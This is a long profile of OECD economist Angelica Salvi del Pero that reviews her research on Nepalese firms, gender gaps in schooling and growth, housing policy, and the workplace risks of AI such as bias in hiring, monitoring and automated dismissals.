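# The career of Angelica Salvi del Pero, OECD economist on artificial intelligence and work

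## Who is Angelica Salvi del Pero, and what did she do before the OECD?

Angelica Salvi del Pero is an Italian economist who works on artificial intelligence (AI) and employment at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a Paris-based body of 38 member countries that compares public policies and advises on them. She joined the OECD in 2010. Comunicazione Italiana's event speaker page, *Angelica Salvi Del Pero*, lists her as Senior Counsellor to the Director for Employment, Labour and Social Affairs, and she leads that directorate's work on the governance of AI in the labour market.

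Salvi del Pero came to AI late in her career, after working on firms in Nepal, gaps between women and men in education and jobs, and housing for poor households. She helps lead the OECD's work on AI and jobs as an economist of labour and social policy, and her biographies list no degree in computing or law.

The directorate covers employment, social policy, international migration and health. Stefano Scarpetta ran it from 2013 until he became the OECD's chief economist on 1 April 2026 (OECD, 2026). Its work in those years included the OECD Jobs Strategy and studies of how ageing populations, digital technology and AI affect labour markets and public services.

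Some of that work appears as working papers, which are easy to mistake for OECD policy. They contain the opinions of their named principal authors, not the official views of the OECD or its members. Those authors are responsible for the argument, but the cover doesn't show who did which part, and Salvi del Pero has nearly always written with others. Her 2022 paper on the ethical risks of AI at work has three authors, according to her entry in RePEc, an online index of economics research.

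### Education and early posts

Salvi del Pero has a first degree in business and economics from the University of Turin, master's degrees in economics from Coripe Piemonte and the University of Wisconsin–Madison, and a doctorate in economics from the University of Milan. The fullest list of her degrees is in JUMP's *Angelica Salvi Del Pero*, a speaker page for the JUMP Forum conference.

Coripe Piemonte is a consortium of universities in Piedmont, the region around Turin, for research and continuing education in economics. Its master's programme dates from the mid-1990s and was the first of its kind in Italy, according to *Master in Economics*, Collegio Carlo Alberto's recruiting flyer for the programme that succeeded it.

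Before 2010 she was also a research fellow at the Centro Studi Luca d'Agliano, a non-profit institute for international and development economics. According to its *Report to the Scientific Advisory Board* (2025), the institute opened in Turin in 1986 and now has a second base in the economics department of the University of Milan, where she took her doctorate. RePEc's *Access Statistics for Angelica Salvi Del Pero* covers five working papers, all from the OECD. Neither her thesis nor any paper from the fellowship has been found.

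Her other known job before the OECD was consulting for the World Bank. Her biographies place both the fellowship and the consultancy before 2010 but don't give exact dates, so their order is unknown and they may have overlapped.

### The Nepal surveys

Her World Bank work is much better documented than the fellowship. In *Nepal's Investment Climate*, Afram and Salvi Del Pero (2012) examined what was holding back private firms in a country with an income of about $400 per person. They used "investment climate" to mean the conditions that affect a firm's chances to invest, hire and grow, such as power supply, roads, credit, labour law and political order.

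Gabi Afram led the World Bank team. According to the book's acknowledgements, Salvi del Pero led the quantitative and survey analysis and did much of the compiling and editing, though the findings belong to both authors. The interviews took place between March and June 2009. Salvi del Pero moved to the OECD in 2010, and the book came out in 2012.

The team used three surveys. In the main one, a contractor interviewed managers at 486 formal firms, meaning firms in urban manufacturing and services that had registered with the tax authority. The lists of firms from the government and trade associations were incomplete and possibly out of date, so the contractor went from block to block and listed 6,755 establishments. It then drew firms at random within groups defined by industry, size and region. Large firms are rare in Nepal, so the sample included extra ones by design. To correct for this,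 the team weighted each firm by the inverse of its chance of selection, so a firm with a one-in-fifty chance counted as fifty firms. Of the 513 firms approached, 95 per cent took part.

Power cuts, one of the problems under study, had been forcing larger manufacturers to close, so the contractor compiling the list had to search two industrial estates to find enough of them.

The same search found 120 informal, or unregistered, firms for the second survey. It missed businesses that operated entirely inside people's homes, so the results are unweighted and do not represent informal business in Nepal as a whole. For the third survey, the contractor interviewed 392 employees, between four and seven at each of 68 formal firms.

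Seventy per cent of formal firms named political instability as their greatest obstacle, compared with 16 per cent for electricity and 8 per cent for access to finance. When managers rated each obstacle separately, 90 per cent called political instability major or very severe, 57 per cent said the same of electricity, and about a quarter said so of transport. The losses they reported make these answers credible. The average firm had 57 power cuts a month, each lasting nearly five hours, and estimated that they cost it 22 per cent of its annual sales. It also lost 44 days a year to civil unrest.

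Informal firms gave a different list: weak demand (41 per cent), access to finance (25 per cent) and political instability (24 per cent). Afram and Salvi Del Pero considered the two rankings the same after allowing for differences in the questionnaires, because formal firms could not choose weak demand and informal firms could not choose electricity. This slightly overstates the similarity. With both items excluded, formal firms still named political instability far more often than finance, while about two more informal firms named finance than political instability.

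Formal and informal firms chose from different options, which also limits what either ranking can show. Informal firms lost 23 per cent of their sales to power cuts, about as much as formal firms, but only 4 per cent of informal firms picked "public infrastructure", the closest option on their list. It is also unknown how many formal firms would have complained of too few customers if that had been an option.

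### What employers and workers saw

The 392 employees worked at firms whose managers had also answered, so the labour chapter could compare the two sides. Workers named the main problem in their job, firms named their main labour market problem, and both named the main cause of trade union action. Her later work on AI also pairs surveys of employers and workers.

| Problem (% naming it) | Workers: main problem | Firms: main problem | Workers: cause of union action | Firms: cause of union action |
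|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salaries | 31.9 | 31.8 | 45.7 | 23.5 |
| Political problems | 16.6 | 57.6 | 28.3 | 66.2 |
| Benefits | 14.5 | 7.6 | 18.6 | 4.4 |
| Leave | 11.2 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 2.9 |
| Working conditions | 10.2 | 0.0 | 3.6 | 0.0 |
| Working hours | 8.7 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| Skills development | 5.1 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| Hiring and firing | 1.8 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Afram and Salvi Del Pero summed this up as most firms pointing to politics and most workers to pay. The description of workers is imprecise, since under a third of them chose pay, the same share as among firms. The main difference was over benefits, leave, working conditions and hours, at least one of which was named by about 45 per cent of workers but only 9 per cent of firms. Workers also said that disputes over leave, hours or conditions seldom led to union action.

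Part of the disagreement may be about what "political" means. The two authors warned that many employers used the word for both shutdowns by parties and disputes with party-linked unions, including disputes over hiring and hours. A manager who loses a day to a party-backed strike over wages can reasonably classify it either way.

The comparison also rests on fewer firms than the chapter implies. The chapter gives the sample as 360 workers, 37 per cent of them in manufacturing, but 360 was the target and 37 per cent is manufacturing's share of the formal firms with five or more staff. The appendix gives the sample as 392 workers, 78 per cent of them in manufacturing. The firms' percentages in the table exactly match what 66 and 68 firms would produce, which suggests that they come only from those workers' employers, not from all 486 firms. If so, the table compares workers with their own employers,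 but the range of firms is narrow, since none of the 68 had fewer than five staff and only two were retailers. The appendix also reports that 88 per cent of retail workers, or seven out of eight, wanted less union activity.

### Obstacles and performance

Managers' complaints do not necessarily show what holds their firms back. In the book, firms that rated political instability a major obstacle sold about 1.04 million rupees' worth of goods and services per worker a year, while the rest sold about 0.40 million. Afram and Salvi Del Pero suggested that instability might be hampering the most productive firms in particular, but advised caution about the comparison because 90 per cent of firms complained. Busy firms may equally complain more because they have more to lose from a shutdown. Neither explanation fully accounts for exporters, which were more productive than other firms but complained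 far less about instability (36 per cent against 92).

No large firm named finance as its main obstacle, which is just as hard to interpret. Good access to banks would explain it, but so would having no plans to expand, a possibility the authors raised themselves.

For a more careful test, they ran regressions to estimate how sales and output per worker varied with each factor, holding the others fixed. They also controlled for investment, the firm's age, industry and region, and whether it exported or had foreign investors. Firms with more frequent power cuts had lower sales and productivity. Firms that drew more of their working capital from banks had higher sales and more value added per worker. The costs of crime and security had no clear link with sales or productivity.

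In the chapter, the team states explicitly that these are correlations. Bank credit may help a firm do well, but banks also prefer to lend to firms that are already doing well, which would produce the same data. Something the survey did not measure, such as good management, could lead to both the loan and the sales. For power cuts, the team used averages by region and industry, which keeps a single firm's peculiarities out of the measure but not other differences between those groups. To separate cause from effect, the team would have needed to follow firms over many years as conditions changed. They had two years of sales figures, and missing answers cut the sample to 170 firms for sales and 83 for value added.

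Afram and Salvi Del Pero's case for fixing the power supply is still strong because it rests on managers' direct estimates of their losses from power cuts, not on the regressions. Their case against Nepal's labour laws is weaker. Employment in organised manufacturing fell by almost 7 per cent between 2001–02 and 2006–07 while investment more than doubled, and they blamed rules that made dismissal slow and expensive. About 60 per cent of large manufacturers complained of those rules, compared with 21 per cent of small ones. But Nepal was in a civil war until 2006, which may also have discouraged hiring.

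Banskota (2012), in *Book Review*, published in a Nepalese tourism journal, strongly recommended the volume to leaders in business and government. Banskota accepted the survey results without examining the methods, and praised the book for showing the economic damage of bad politics without discussing politics. The one criticism was that the book did not cover the institutions that design and carry out policy, particularly private-sector organisations, which Banskota thought party divisions had badly weakened. This omission matters because the authors wanted government and business to agree on reforms through a new forum for dialogue, the Nepal Business Forum. If Banskota was right, business would have had little bargaining power there.

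## What did she research in the OECD's Social Policy Division?

Salvi del Pero started at the OECD as an economist in the Social Policy Division, part of the employment directorate, where she worked first on gender differences and then on housing. In *A Snapshot of Gender Differences in Education*, a short text from a ministers' meeting in May 2011, she gave her post as "administrator (Gender)". According to JUMP, she also worked on poverty and income distribution, though none of her listed papers is mainly about either.

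Her work in the division mostly compared countries and reviewed their policies, whereas in Nepal she had analysed a survey of individual firms. The comparisons used existing statistics and governments' answers to a questionnaire. Only the papers on economic growth relied heavily on econometrics.

### Boys and girls in education

*A Bird's Eye View of Gender Differences in Education in OECD Countries* (Salvi del Pero and Bytchkova, 2013) reported that women in OECD countries had caught up with men in years of schooling by 2010 but still studied different subjects. Between 1950 and 2010, the average schooling of adults aged 25 to 64 rose from 6.3 to 11.3 years for men and from 5.6 to 11.3 for women. Among people aged 25 to 34, 42 per cent of women and 33 per cent of men had a degree or other tertiary qualification. Among those aged 55 to 64, the share was still higher for men. Japan was the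 only OECD country with data where young men entered academic degree programmes at a higher rate than young women.

Girls and boys differed much less in their test scores than in what they went on to study. In PISA, the OECD's test of 15-year-olds, girls read better than boys in every country, boys did better at mathematics in most, and science scores hardly differed. Salvi Del Pero put the average gap in mathematics scores at 2 per cent. The gap in mathematics and computer science degrees was 64 per cent, so women earned about 36 for every 100 that men earned. Women took the vast majority of degrees in the arts and humanities.

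Average ability at 15 explains little of the gender difference in degrees, although an average can hide differences among the strongest pupils. Salvi del Pero and Bytchkova linked subject choice to pupils' attitudes and their confidence in each subject, and thought social norms influenced both. To explain women's progress, they pointed to better job prospects, since a girl who expects to have a career has more reason to get a degree. They also suggested that growing up in a poor household harms boys' schooling more than girls'.

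They gave two reasons for governments to care about the gaps. The first is that boys who do badly at school risk unemployment and poverty, while many women choose subjects that lead to lower-paid occupations. The second is that if social pressure rather than preference or ability causes the gaps, talent is wasted and the economy grows more slowly.

### Does equal schooling raise growth?

The evidence on growth came from an earlier paper. Thévenon, Ali and colleagues (2012), in *Effects of Reducing Gender Gaps in Education and Labour Force Participation*, studied 30 OECD countries from 1960 to 2008. Salvi del Pero was the last of its four named authors. They started from a standard growth model in which a country's output depends on four things:

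Y = K^α H^β (AL)^(1−α−β)

Here Y is output, K is physical capital such as machines and buildings, H is human capital, L is labour and A is technology. The exponents α and β give the percentage rise in output from a 1 per cent rise in each kind of capital. The authors measured human capital by average years of schooling and then added the ratio of women's years to men's. They could not enter women's and men's schooling separately because the two were so closely correlated (0.99) that no regression could reliably tell their effects apart.

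That problem may explain some strange earlier results. In 1994 the economists Robert Barro and Jong-Wha Lee found that men's schooling raised growth and women's lowered it. Later researchers using another method found the reverse.

Thévenon and colleagues separated each country's long-run path from its yearly ups and downs. Their preferred method let countries approach that path at different speeds but assumed that schooling had the same long-run effect everywhere. With this method, a 1 per cent rise in average schooling went with 0.94 per cent more output per person of working age, and a 1 per cent rise in the ratio of women's schooling to men's, with the average unchanged, went with 0.81 per cent more. In the simpler model without the ratio, an extra year of schooling for the whole population went with about 10 per cent more output per person.

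They used these elasticities to calculate how much schooling had contributed to past growth. Average schooling grew by 1.2 per cent a year, which, multiplied by the elasticity of 0.94, gives about 1.1 percentage points of growth a year. That is about half of the 2.1 per cent annual growth in output per person. They credited just over half of schooling's contribution to women, which matches women's share of the extra years of schooling. Between 1960 and 2010, women gained 5.4 years and men 4.7.

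This result concerns an increase in women's schooling. Making schooling more equal between women and men had a far smaller effect, which the authors put at 0.07 percentage points of growth a year. Their estimate was this low because they took the ratio of women's to men's schooling to have risen by only 0.09 per cent a year. Their own averages for 1960 and 2010 imply a rise of about 0.23 per cent a year, which would bring the effect to nearly 0.2 points. Salvi del Pero and Bytchkova later did not clearly separate more schooling from more equal schooling when they credited half of schooling's contribution to women's improvement "compared to men's".

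The 2012 paper also misdescribes its results in two places. Its conclusion attributes just over 60 per cent of growth to schooling, the share implied by the model without the ratio. It also describes the 0.81 as the gain from equal schooling compared with no schooling for women. The model cannot make that comparison because it uses the logarithm of the ratio, and zero has no logarithm.

Growth might also increase schooling, since richer countries can afford more of it. To test this, the authors ran another estimate using past values to predict current ones, and the effect of the ratio stayed positive (1.08). But averaging separate estimates for each country gave 0.87 with a standard error of 2.40, which is indistinguishable from zero. A test did not reject their assumption that the effect was the same across countries, but it was unlikely to, given how imprecise the country estimates were.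 They acknowledged that they had not fully controlled for unobserved influences that countries share, and could not explain why equal schooling might raise growth. The paper is good evidence that schooling and growth rose together, but weaker evidence on how much equal schooling itself contributes to growth.

Thévenon and Salvi del Pero developed the schooling half of the paper into *Gender Equality (f)or Economic Growth?* (2014), a working paper from INED, France's national institute for demographic studies, and then into a journal article, *Gender Equality for Economic Growth* (2015). In the article, they split the five decades into shorter periods and found that equal schooling had a stronger effect on growth in the most recent ones. The result also held when they left out countries where schooling had risen faster than average, so it does not depend on a few countries catching up. Neither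 check rules out other factors that may have influenced both schooling and growth.

### The employment projection

The 2012 paper's other well-known figure is that OECD economies would be 12 per cent larger in 2030, on average, if women joined the labour force at the same rate as men. Thévenon and colleagues calculated this from the OECD's existing long-term forecasts, not from the regressions, by changing one input, the share of women in work or looking for it. In one scenario the gap between men's and women's participation stayed as it was in 2010, and in others it shrank by half, by three quarters or completely by 2030.

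Suppose, in round numbers, that 60 of every 100 men and 40 of every 100 women are in the labour force. That makes 100 workers per 200 adults. If the women's rate rises to 60 per cent, there are 120 workers. Assuming that population, the unemployment rate, technology and skill per worker stay as forecast, and that capital grows in proportion to output, 20 per cent more workers produce 20 per cent more output. Spread over 20 years, that adds about 0.9 percentage points to annual growth.

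Italy, where the gap was large, gained more than 20 per cent. Finland, Iceland and Sweden gained less than 5 per cent because their gaps were already small. Halving the gap gave an average gain of 6 per cent.

The calculation assumes that the new workers find jobs as easily as everyone else and produce as much. It also leaves out the unpaid care that many of them already do, which someone else would have to do, with or without pay. The paper describes the result as a potential gain, not a definitive scenario, and notes that ageing populations would need more care. The figure is best read as an estimate of what the unused workforce could produce. OECD economists have since returned to the question in *Gender equality and economic growth*, again using a long-term forecasting model.

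### Should the case for equality rest on growth?

In *The new spirit of neoliberalism*, Périvier and Sénac, two researchers at Sciences Po in Paris, raise an objection of principle to estimates like these. They cite the INED version in passing, as one of many publications that put a value on women's education. They accept cost-benefit analysis for choosing the cheapest way to reach equality, but object to using it to decide whether equality is worth pursuing, because a principle that must be justified by its economic return becomes optional.

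Périvier and Sénac mainly argue that equality may not always benefit the economy. They cite the economist Stéphanie Seguino, who found that wage discrimination against women had helped some export economies grow by attracting foreign investment. They also recall that in 1994, when unemployment was high, France extended an allowance that encouraged unskilled mothers to stay at home for three years on half the minimum wage. Not everyone gains when discrimination ends, since a man who got a better-qualified woman's job would lose it. They see the issue as how to share wealth fairly, however much there is.

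Thévenon and colleagues did not make equality conditional on growth. They began with the benefits of education for health, poverty and social cohesion, and wrote that equal investment in schooling gives both sexes "the means to contribute to a better society". But the paper's title and most of its pages are about growth, and its review of earlier research supports the objection. A government that had based its policy on Barro and Lee's 1994 regression would have had a reason to stop educating girls. The estimates can help to persuade a finance ministry, but they are too sensitive to method to be the only argument for equality.

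### Comparing housing policies

By 2016 Salvi del Pero was writing about housing. *Policies to promote access to good-quality affordable housing in OECD countries* (Salvi del Pero, Adema and colleagues, 2016) compared what governments wanted from housing policy with what they paid for. The division had sent a questionnaire to every OECD member and Latvia, and 29 countries replied, though not all answered every part. All 26 that described their aims put access to housing among their top five. The paper also used six household surveys covering 28 countries to examine the position of households.

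They counted a household as "overburdened" if it spent more than 40 per cent of its disposable (after-tax) income on rent or mortgage payments. On average, 16 per cent of private tenants, 11 per cent of owners with a mortgage and 9 per cent of tenants with subsidised rents were overburdened. In the poorest fifth of households, 39 per cent of private tenants and mortgage payers were.

The cut-off is a convention, and Australia and the United States use 30 per cent. When the authors added water, energy, repairs and other costs, which they could do only for European countries, the share of overburdened private tenants there rose to 31 per cent. The ratio also does not capture families who keep costs down by living in cramped or run-down homes, so the authors measured housing quality separately and found 15 per cent of households overcrowded.

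The European survey's method also makes housing allowances look less helpful than they are, which affects comparisons of policies. These allowances are payments towards housing costs that usually depend on income. The survey counts them as income but does not subtract them from the rent. For example, a tenant might have 800 euros of other income, a 200-euro allowance and a rent of 500 euros. Under the survey method, the tenant spends 500 out of 1,000 euros on rent, or 50 per cent, and is overburdened. Subtracting the allowance from both figures gives 300 out of 800, or 37.5 per cent, and the tenant is not overburdened.

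Salvi del Pero and colleagues found that each of the main forms of support had a different weakness:

| Form of support | Reported spending (% of GDP) | Advantages | Drawbacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help for buyers and owners | Up to 2.3 | Grants and guarantees often go to first-time buyers on low incomes | Tax relief favours richer households and often pushes up house prices |
| Social rental housing | 0.1 to 0.6, from central government | Poorer households are the majority of tenants in many countries | Funding is falling in many countries, and tenants have less incentive to move |
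| Housing allowances | 0.6 to 1.8 | Access is fairer where allowances are a legal right, and tenants can move more easily | Rents may rise, and vulnerable tenants may not find good homes |

Subsidies for home buyers can raise house prices when builders cannot build more homes to meet demand. If every buyer receives 10,000 euros but planning rules keep the number of homes fixed, buyers bid against one another with the extra money, and much of it goes to sellers. Housing allowances can raise rents in the same way.

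The authors criticised support for owners most sharply. Many governments claimed to favour neither owning nor renting, yet where figures existed, owners received considerable support compared with tenants. Poor households are less likely than others to own a home, so this support often did not reach those who needed it most. The criticism is fair for mortgage tax relief but less so for support to owners in general, because on average 54 per cent of the poorest fifth of households owned their homes.

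The paper reviewed policies but did not estimate their effects. Its authors described it as a scoping paper and warned that the spending data were too patchy for a full comparison. The questionnaire also left out planning and land use, which affect whether a subsidy leads to more homes or just higher prices. The OECD's later *Tackling the affordability gap through increased supply of affordable and social housing* gives supply more weight, attributing high housing costs to limits on building and too little public investment.

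Only one of Salvi del Pero's five OECD working papers has no co-author. RePEc lists it as *Housing policy in Chile* (2016), a case study of two programmes for low-income households. They were probably a subsidy for buyers and an allowance for tenants, since the comparative paper discusses Chile under both headings. Chile has almost no social rental housing, so these are its main ways of helping poor households with housing costs. About 9 per cent of its urban population lived in slums, and one of the government's stated aims was to reduce the number of slums.

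## How did she come to work on AI, and what did her first paper on it find?

Salvi del Pero became a senior adviser in the directorate about three years before the earliest evidence that she worked on AI. The OECD (2017) listed her as "Senior Advisor" among the principal contacts in the directorate's brochure for 2017–18, a year after her two housing papers came out. An undated JUMP biography describes the job as promoting work across all the directorate's fields and does not mention AI.

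EconPapers' list of her publications, *Details about Angelica Salvi Del Pero*, has two papers from 2016 and then none until 2022. The list would not include speeches or briefings for the director, so the gap doesn't show how much she wrote.

The first signs of her work on AI date from early 2021. That January, Lane and Saint-Martin (2021) thanked her and other colleagues for comments in *The impact of Artificial Intelligence on the labour market*, a review of research on AI and jobs. Lane and Saint-Martin found no overall fall in employment or wages in the occupations most exposed to AI, but warned that monitoring by AI could put workers under stress. Her speaker page for a 2021 OECD conference lists her as the director's senior adviser and the leader of the work on the ethics of AI in the workplace. Her profile on OECD.AI, the organisation's website on AI policy, links her to a panel on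 that subject dated 6 February 2021, but does not give her role.

No source found gives her reasons for the move. The directorate was already studying technology and jobs when she became an adviser. Its Future of Work initiative, described in the 2017 brochure, started from an estimate that 9 per cent of jobs in OECD countries were at high risk of automation and another 25 per cent would change significantly. Her job covered the whole directorate, which probably made her a natural choice for a subject that involves hiring, health, discrimination and labour law. She may have asked for the subject, or the director may have given it to her.

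The conference and the ethics work were both part of AI-WIPS, the OECD programme on AI in Work, Innovation, Productivity and Skills. The German labour ministry supports the programme, which complements the ministry's own AI observatory. AI-WIPS gives governments evidence on how AI affects jobs, skills and social policy. It also aims to make the adoption of AI at work effective, beneficial to all and acceptable to the public, so it focuses more on how employers should use AI than on whether they should.

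The OECD said on its page for the ethics work that the ultimate aim was a set of standards and safeguards for AI in the workplace, and it named Salvi del Pero as the contact. Her first paper on AI, an earlier step towards that aim, surveyed the risks and what governments were doing about them.

### How the authors built the paper

*Using Artificial Intelligence in the workplace* (Salvi Del Pero, Wyckoff and Vourc'h, 2022) sorts the risks into four groups based on the OECD AI Principles, non-binding standards that OECD countries adopted in May 2019 and amended in 2024. The 2019 text has five principles: AI should benefit people and the planet; it should respect human rights and fairness; it should be transparent and explainable; it should be robust, secure and safe; and someone should be accountable for it. The paper uses the last four and leaves out the first because other AI-WIPS reports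 dealt with it.

The paper reviews academic studies, press reports, surveys and court rulings. Its authors ran no survey or experiment of their own, but they held two meetings with AI developers, employers, trade unions and academics. They thanked 31 people who had either taken part in these meetings or spoken at the AI-WIPS conferences, including staff of IBM, Microsoft and Unilever, American and Australian equality officials, and unionists from Britain, Germany, Sweden and the United States. The policy chapter also uses interviews from 2021 and a database of more than 700 government initiatives on AI.

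They set out to catalogue risks, not to weigh them against benefits, and they did not claim that AI is a greater ethical risk than human managers. Most of their evidence consists of single cases, which can prove that a harm is possible and show how it happens, but not how common it is.

Surveys available in 2022 could not settle that either, because their definitions and samples differed too much to compare the results. National surveys in Canada, Denmark, France and Korea had found that between 2 and 11 per cent of firms used AI, while 56 per cent of respondents to a 2021 survey by the consultancy McKinsey reported using it in at least one business function.

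In a 2018 survey of seven countries, 76 per cent of workers thought AI might bring more surveillance and 65 per cent thought it might dehumanise work. Both shares were higher among those who already used AI at work. Salvi Del Pero and colleagues suggested that using AI makes people more aware of its risks. Another possibility is that employers who adopt AI early also monitor their staff more.

### Privacy, dignity and bias

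The risks to human rights involve privacy, fairness, agency (a person's power to make decisions) and dignity. Monitoring is much older than AI, but a supervisor can watch only so many people. Software removes that limit by combining emails, location, video and readings from wearable devices. ActivTrak, which sells monitoring software, went from 50 client companies to 800 in March 2020 alone, as offices closed for the pandemic. Data collected for one purpose can also end up being used for another, which Salvi del Pero and her co-authors called "function creep". An employer might collect heart-rate data to protect workers' health and later use it in deciding on a promotion, because the same data gives clues to how well a person copes with strain.

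Workers lose agency when software measures only some parts of their job, because they concentrate on those parts and neglect the rest, even against their own judgement. Some warehouse systems leave workers no say even in how they move their limbs. The paper acknowledges that such extreme uses are rare and that the evidence on them is preliminary.

AI has a low standard to beat on fairness. Thirty years of American experiments found that white applicants got 36 per cent more callbacks than equally qualified black applicants, with little improvement between 1989 and 2015. A tool that applies the same rules to everyone could do better. But developers usually train hiring tools on past decisions, so the tools learn any bias in them. Amazon trained one for technical jobs on ten years of its own hiring decisions, made when most of the industry's workers were men, and the tool marked women down.

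Deleting applicants' sex from the data does not solve this, because other details can indicate it. Boys have tended to start programming earlier than girls, so a tool that favours an early start will favour men even without data on sex. A biased tool also affects more people than a biased manager does, because it applies the same bias to every applicant at every firm that uses it.

### Which kind of fairness?

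To correct a biased tool, a developer first has to define fairness, and Salvi Del Pero and colleagues reported that specialists in machine learning had no agreed definition. They listed six. Three of them compare results between groups:

- Demographic parity means selecting the same share of each group.
- Equalised odds means making mistakes at the same rate in each group, both in rejecting qualified people and in accepting unqualified ones.
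- Predictive parity means that the same share of those selected turn out to be qualified.

An invented example shows why a tool cannot always satisfy all three. Groups A and B have 100 applicants each, of whom 50 in A and 30 in B are qualified. A perfectly accurate tool selects only those 80 people, so it meets the last two definitions, but it selects 50% of A and 30% of B. Although choosing 40 from each group equalises the selection rates, it rejects 10 qualified people in A and accepts 10 unqualified people in B.

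Real tools make mistakes, which adds another conflict. Suppose a tool accepts 80 per cent of the qualified people and 10 per cent of the unqualified people in each group. Its error rates are the same for both groups, but a person it selects from A is more likely to be qualified than a person it selects from B.

| Illustrative tool | Selected (A / B) | Qualified but rejected (A / B) | Unqualified but selected (A / B) | Share of those selected who are qualified (A / B) |
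|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly accurate | 50 / 30 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 100% / 100% |
| Equal selection | 40 / 40 | 10 / 0 | 0 / 10 | 100% / 75% |
| Equal error rates | 45 / 31 | 10 / 6 | 5 / 7 | 89% / 77% |

The authors concluded that the choice between definitions is a value judgement, which may differ between cultures and between uses of AI. They also noted that adding a fairness requirement usually makes a tool less accurate, as it does in the example. Both points depend on knowing who is qualified. Employers often don't know this and must rely on past ratings or promotions. If those were biased against B, some of its 70 "unqualified" applicants could do the job, and equal selection might be more accurate.

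Most sellers of English-language hiring tools tested them with the four-fifths rule, which requires one group's selection rate to be at least 80 per cent of another's. The perfectly accurate tool fails this test because 30 is 60 per cent of 50. With the same 80 places, the closest split to that which passes is 44 and 36.

A tool can also pass and still be unfair. If it has learned mainly from men's careers, it may be good at spotting the best men but poor at spotting the best women. An employer who then interviews equal numbers of each will meet the strongest men but women of mixed ability, and will probably hire a man. She and her co-authors proposed collecting better data on under-represented groups, though they recognised that holding more personal information increases the risk to privacy.

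### Explaining a decision

In the paper, transparency at work means that people should know that an AI system is involved, understand its result and be able to challenge it. All three were missing at Xsolla, a company based in Russia that dismissed about 150 people by email in August 2021. An AI system had rated their productivity from data such as their activity in email and virtual meetings. Staff had not known about the system, and no manager considered their individual circumstances before the dismissals. The chief executive promised to review complaints only after the press reported the story.

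Asking employees to consent to monitoring does little to help, because they may lose their jobs if they refuse, whereas a customer who dislikes an app can delete it. Many employers put the request in the employment contract.

An explanation can be given without revealing the whole program. It can list the factors that counted for and against someone, with their weights, or name what would have changed the result, such as better English and three more years of experience. A company that guards its software as a trade secret could disclose which factors its system uses but not their weights. The authors compared this partial solution to food labels, which list the ingredients but not the recipe. It would expose an improper factor, but a rejected applicant would still not know which factor had made the difference.

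The authors also thought a well-designed system could improve on human managers, who often explain their decisions badly or not at all, by giving every worker an explanation in the same form.

### Safety and accountability

In the paper's examples on safety, the danger comes more from the targets that managers attach to software than from faults in the software. UPS, the delivery company, used sensors to check that its drivers wore seat belts, and it also timed their deliveries. The sensors worked as designed, but many drivers, under pressure to save seconds, buckled the belt behind them, which satisfied the sensor and left them unprotected.

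Other risks come from the technology itself. An AI system may fail when a workplace differs from its training data, and a robot that moves around and makes its own decisions is harder for the people beside it to predict. Hackers can corrupt training data or steal the detailed records that monitoring produces. But AI can also take over dangerous work. Robots can now sort some of the rubbish in waste management, where US workers died on the job at about five times the average rate in 2020.

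Accountability means that a specific person or organisation is responsible for an AI system. Suppose a small firm buys a hiring tool that works worse on its applicants than it did in the developer's tests. The developer can blame the firm for using the tool in the wrong setting, and the firm can reply that it was never shown how the tool worked. Salvi Del Pero and colleagues expected most of the responsibility to fall on employers, and worried that small firms could not afford lawsuits.

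One common answer is to keep a human "in the loop", meaning that someone must approve each decision, or "on the loop", meaning that someone can watch and step in. The authors did not settle which decisions need this. Their evidence also suggests that approval may not be a real check, because hospitals that judge doctors on efficiency may press them to follow a diagnostic system's advice despite its known shortcomings. A manager who has to approve hundreds of automated ratings in an afternoon is in much the same position.

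### Audits and "ethics washing"

The authors thought algorithmic audits could improve accountability if done carefully. In such an audit, an outsider examines how well a system and an employer's use of it comply with the law or a set of ethical principles. Drawing on other experts, the authors said the auditor must be independent, have access to the data, code and model, test the system on a representative range of people, and check that the company has not doctored the data. They also said workers should be able to read the results and unions should take part in the process.

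Weak rules would produce what one critic called "checkbox certification". In November 2021, for example, New York City's council banned automated hiring and promotion tools that had not had a bias audit within the past year, but the law gave few details of what an audit involves or who may carry one out. It covered race, ethnicity and sex, but not other protected groups, such as disabled people.

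Such vagueness is a problem because fairness is disputed. An auditor who counted mistakes would pass the perfectly accurate tool in the example above, while one who applied the four-fifths rule would fail it, so a company free to choose its auditor could determine the result.

"Ethics washing" is the use of voluntary codes and ethics boards to look responsible without changing much, sometimes to head off regulation. The paper cited studies that found such efforts had little effect on behaviour, and said that a "Pick your own ethics" approach must not take precedence over the law. The same criticism could apply to the OECD AI Principles, which are also voluntary, but one case in the paper suggests that they can still have some force. HireVue, an American company, sold software that assessed job applicants partly by their facial expressions. A privacy group complained to the US consumer protection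 regulator that this was deceptive and fell short of the OECD AI Principles, and the company later dropped the facial analysis. The complaint relied on a binding law against deceptive practices and used the principles as a measure of good conduct.

### Automated decisions in court

Some of the paper's strongest examples come from Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The article gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects. Salvi Del Pero and colleagues described the cases as they stood in 2022.

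In March 2021 a court in Amsterdam ordered two ride-hailing companies, Uber and Ola, to disclose data their systems used to manage drivers. Ola also had to explain the logic by which its system suspended drivers and docked their pay without human involvement. The court found that these were automated decisions under Article 22, apparently the first such finding by any court. In another Dutch case, four drivers from Britain and Portugal sued Uber after its algorithm closed their accounts for alleged fraud. Uber had told them it could not say which of their actions were suspicious, and they had no way to appeal. The court ordered Uber to take them back because the algorithm alone had made the decision.

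These rulings have limited reach because Article 22 covers only decisions made by software alone. According to research cited in the paper, algorithmic management, in which software directs, monitors or evaluates workers, is rarely fully automatic. More often, software produces a rating and a manager acts on it. If the manager really considers the case, Article 22 doesn't apply, even if the rating heavily influenced the decision. The authors thought Article 22 had discouraged full automation in Europe, but warned that courts had decided few cases.

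Older laws covered some of what Article 22 might not. A court in Bologna ruled against Deliveroo, a food delivery company whose algorithm gave the best shifts to riders with high reliability scores. Riders who booked a shift and failed to log in within 15 minutes of its start lost points, whether because of laziness, illness or a strike. The court called this indirect discrimination, since a rule that looked neutral put riders with a legitimate reason for absence at a disadvantage. Deliveroo, which had already dropped the system, objected that the court had relied on hypothetical cases rather than actual riders.

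In Houston, Texas, some teachers lost their jobs after an algorithm rated them by their pupils' test scores. No one explained to them how the algorithm worked or how they could improve. In 2017 a federal court held that their right to challenge a dismissal outweighed the developer's trade secrets. The developer still refused to disclose the algorithm, and Houston stopped using it to evaluate teachers.

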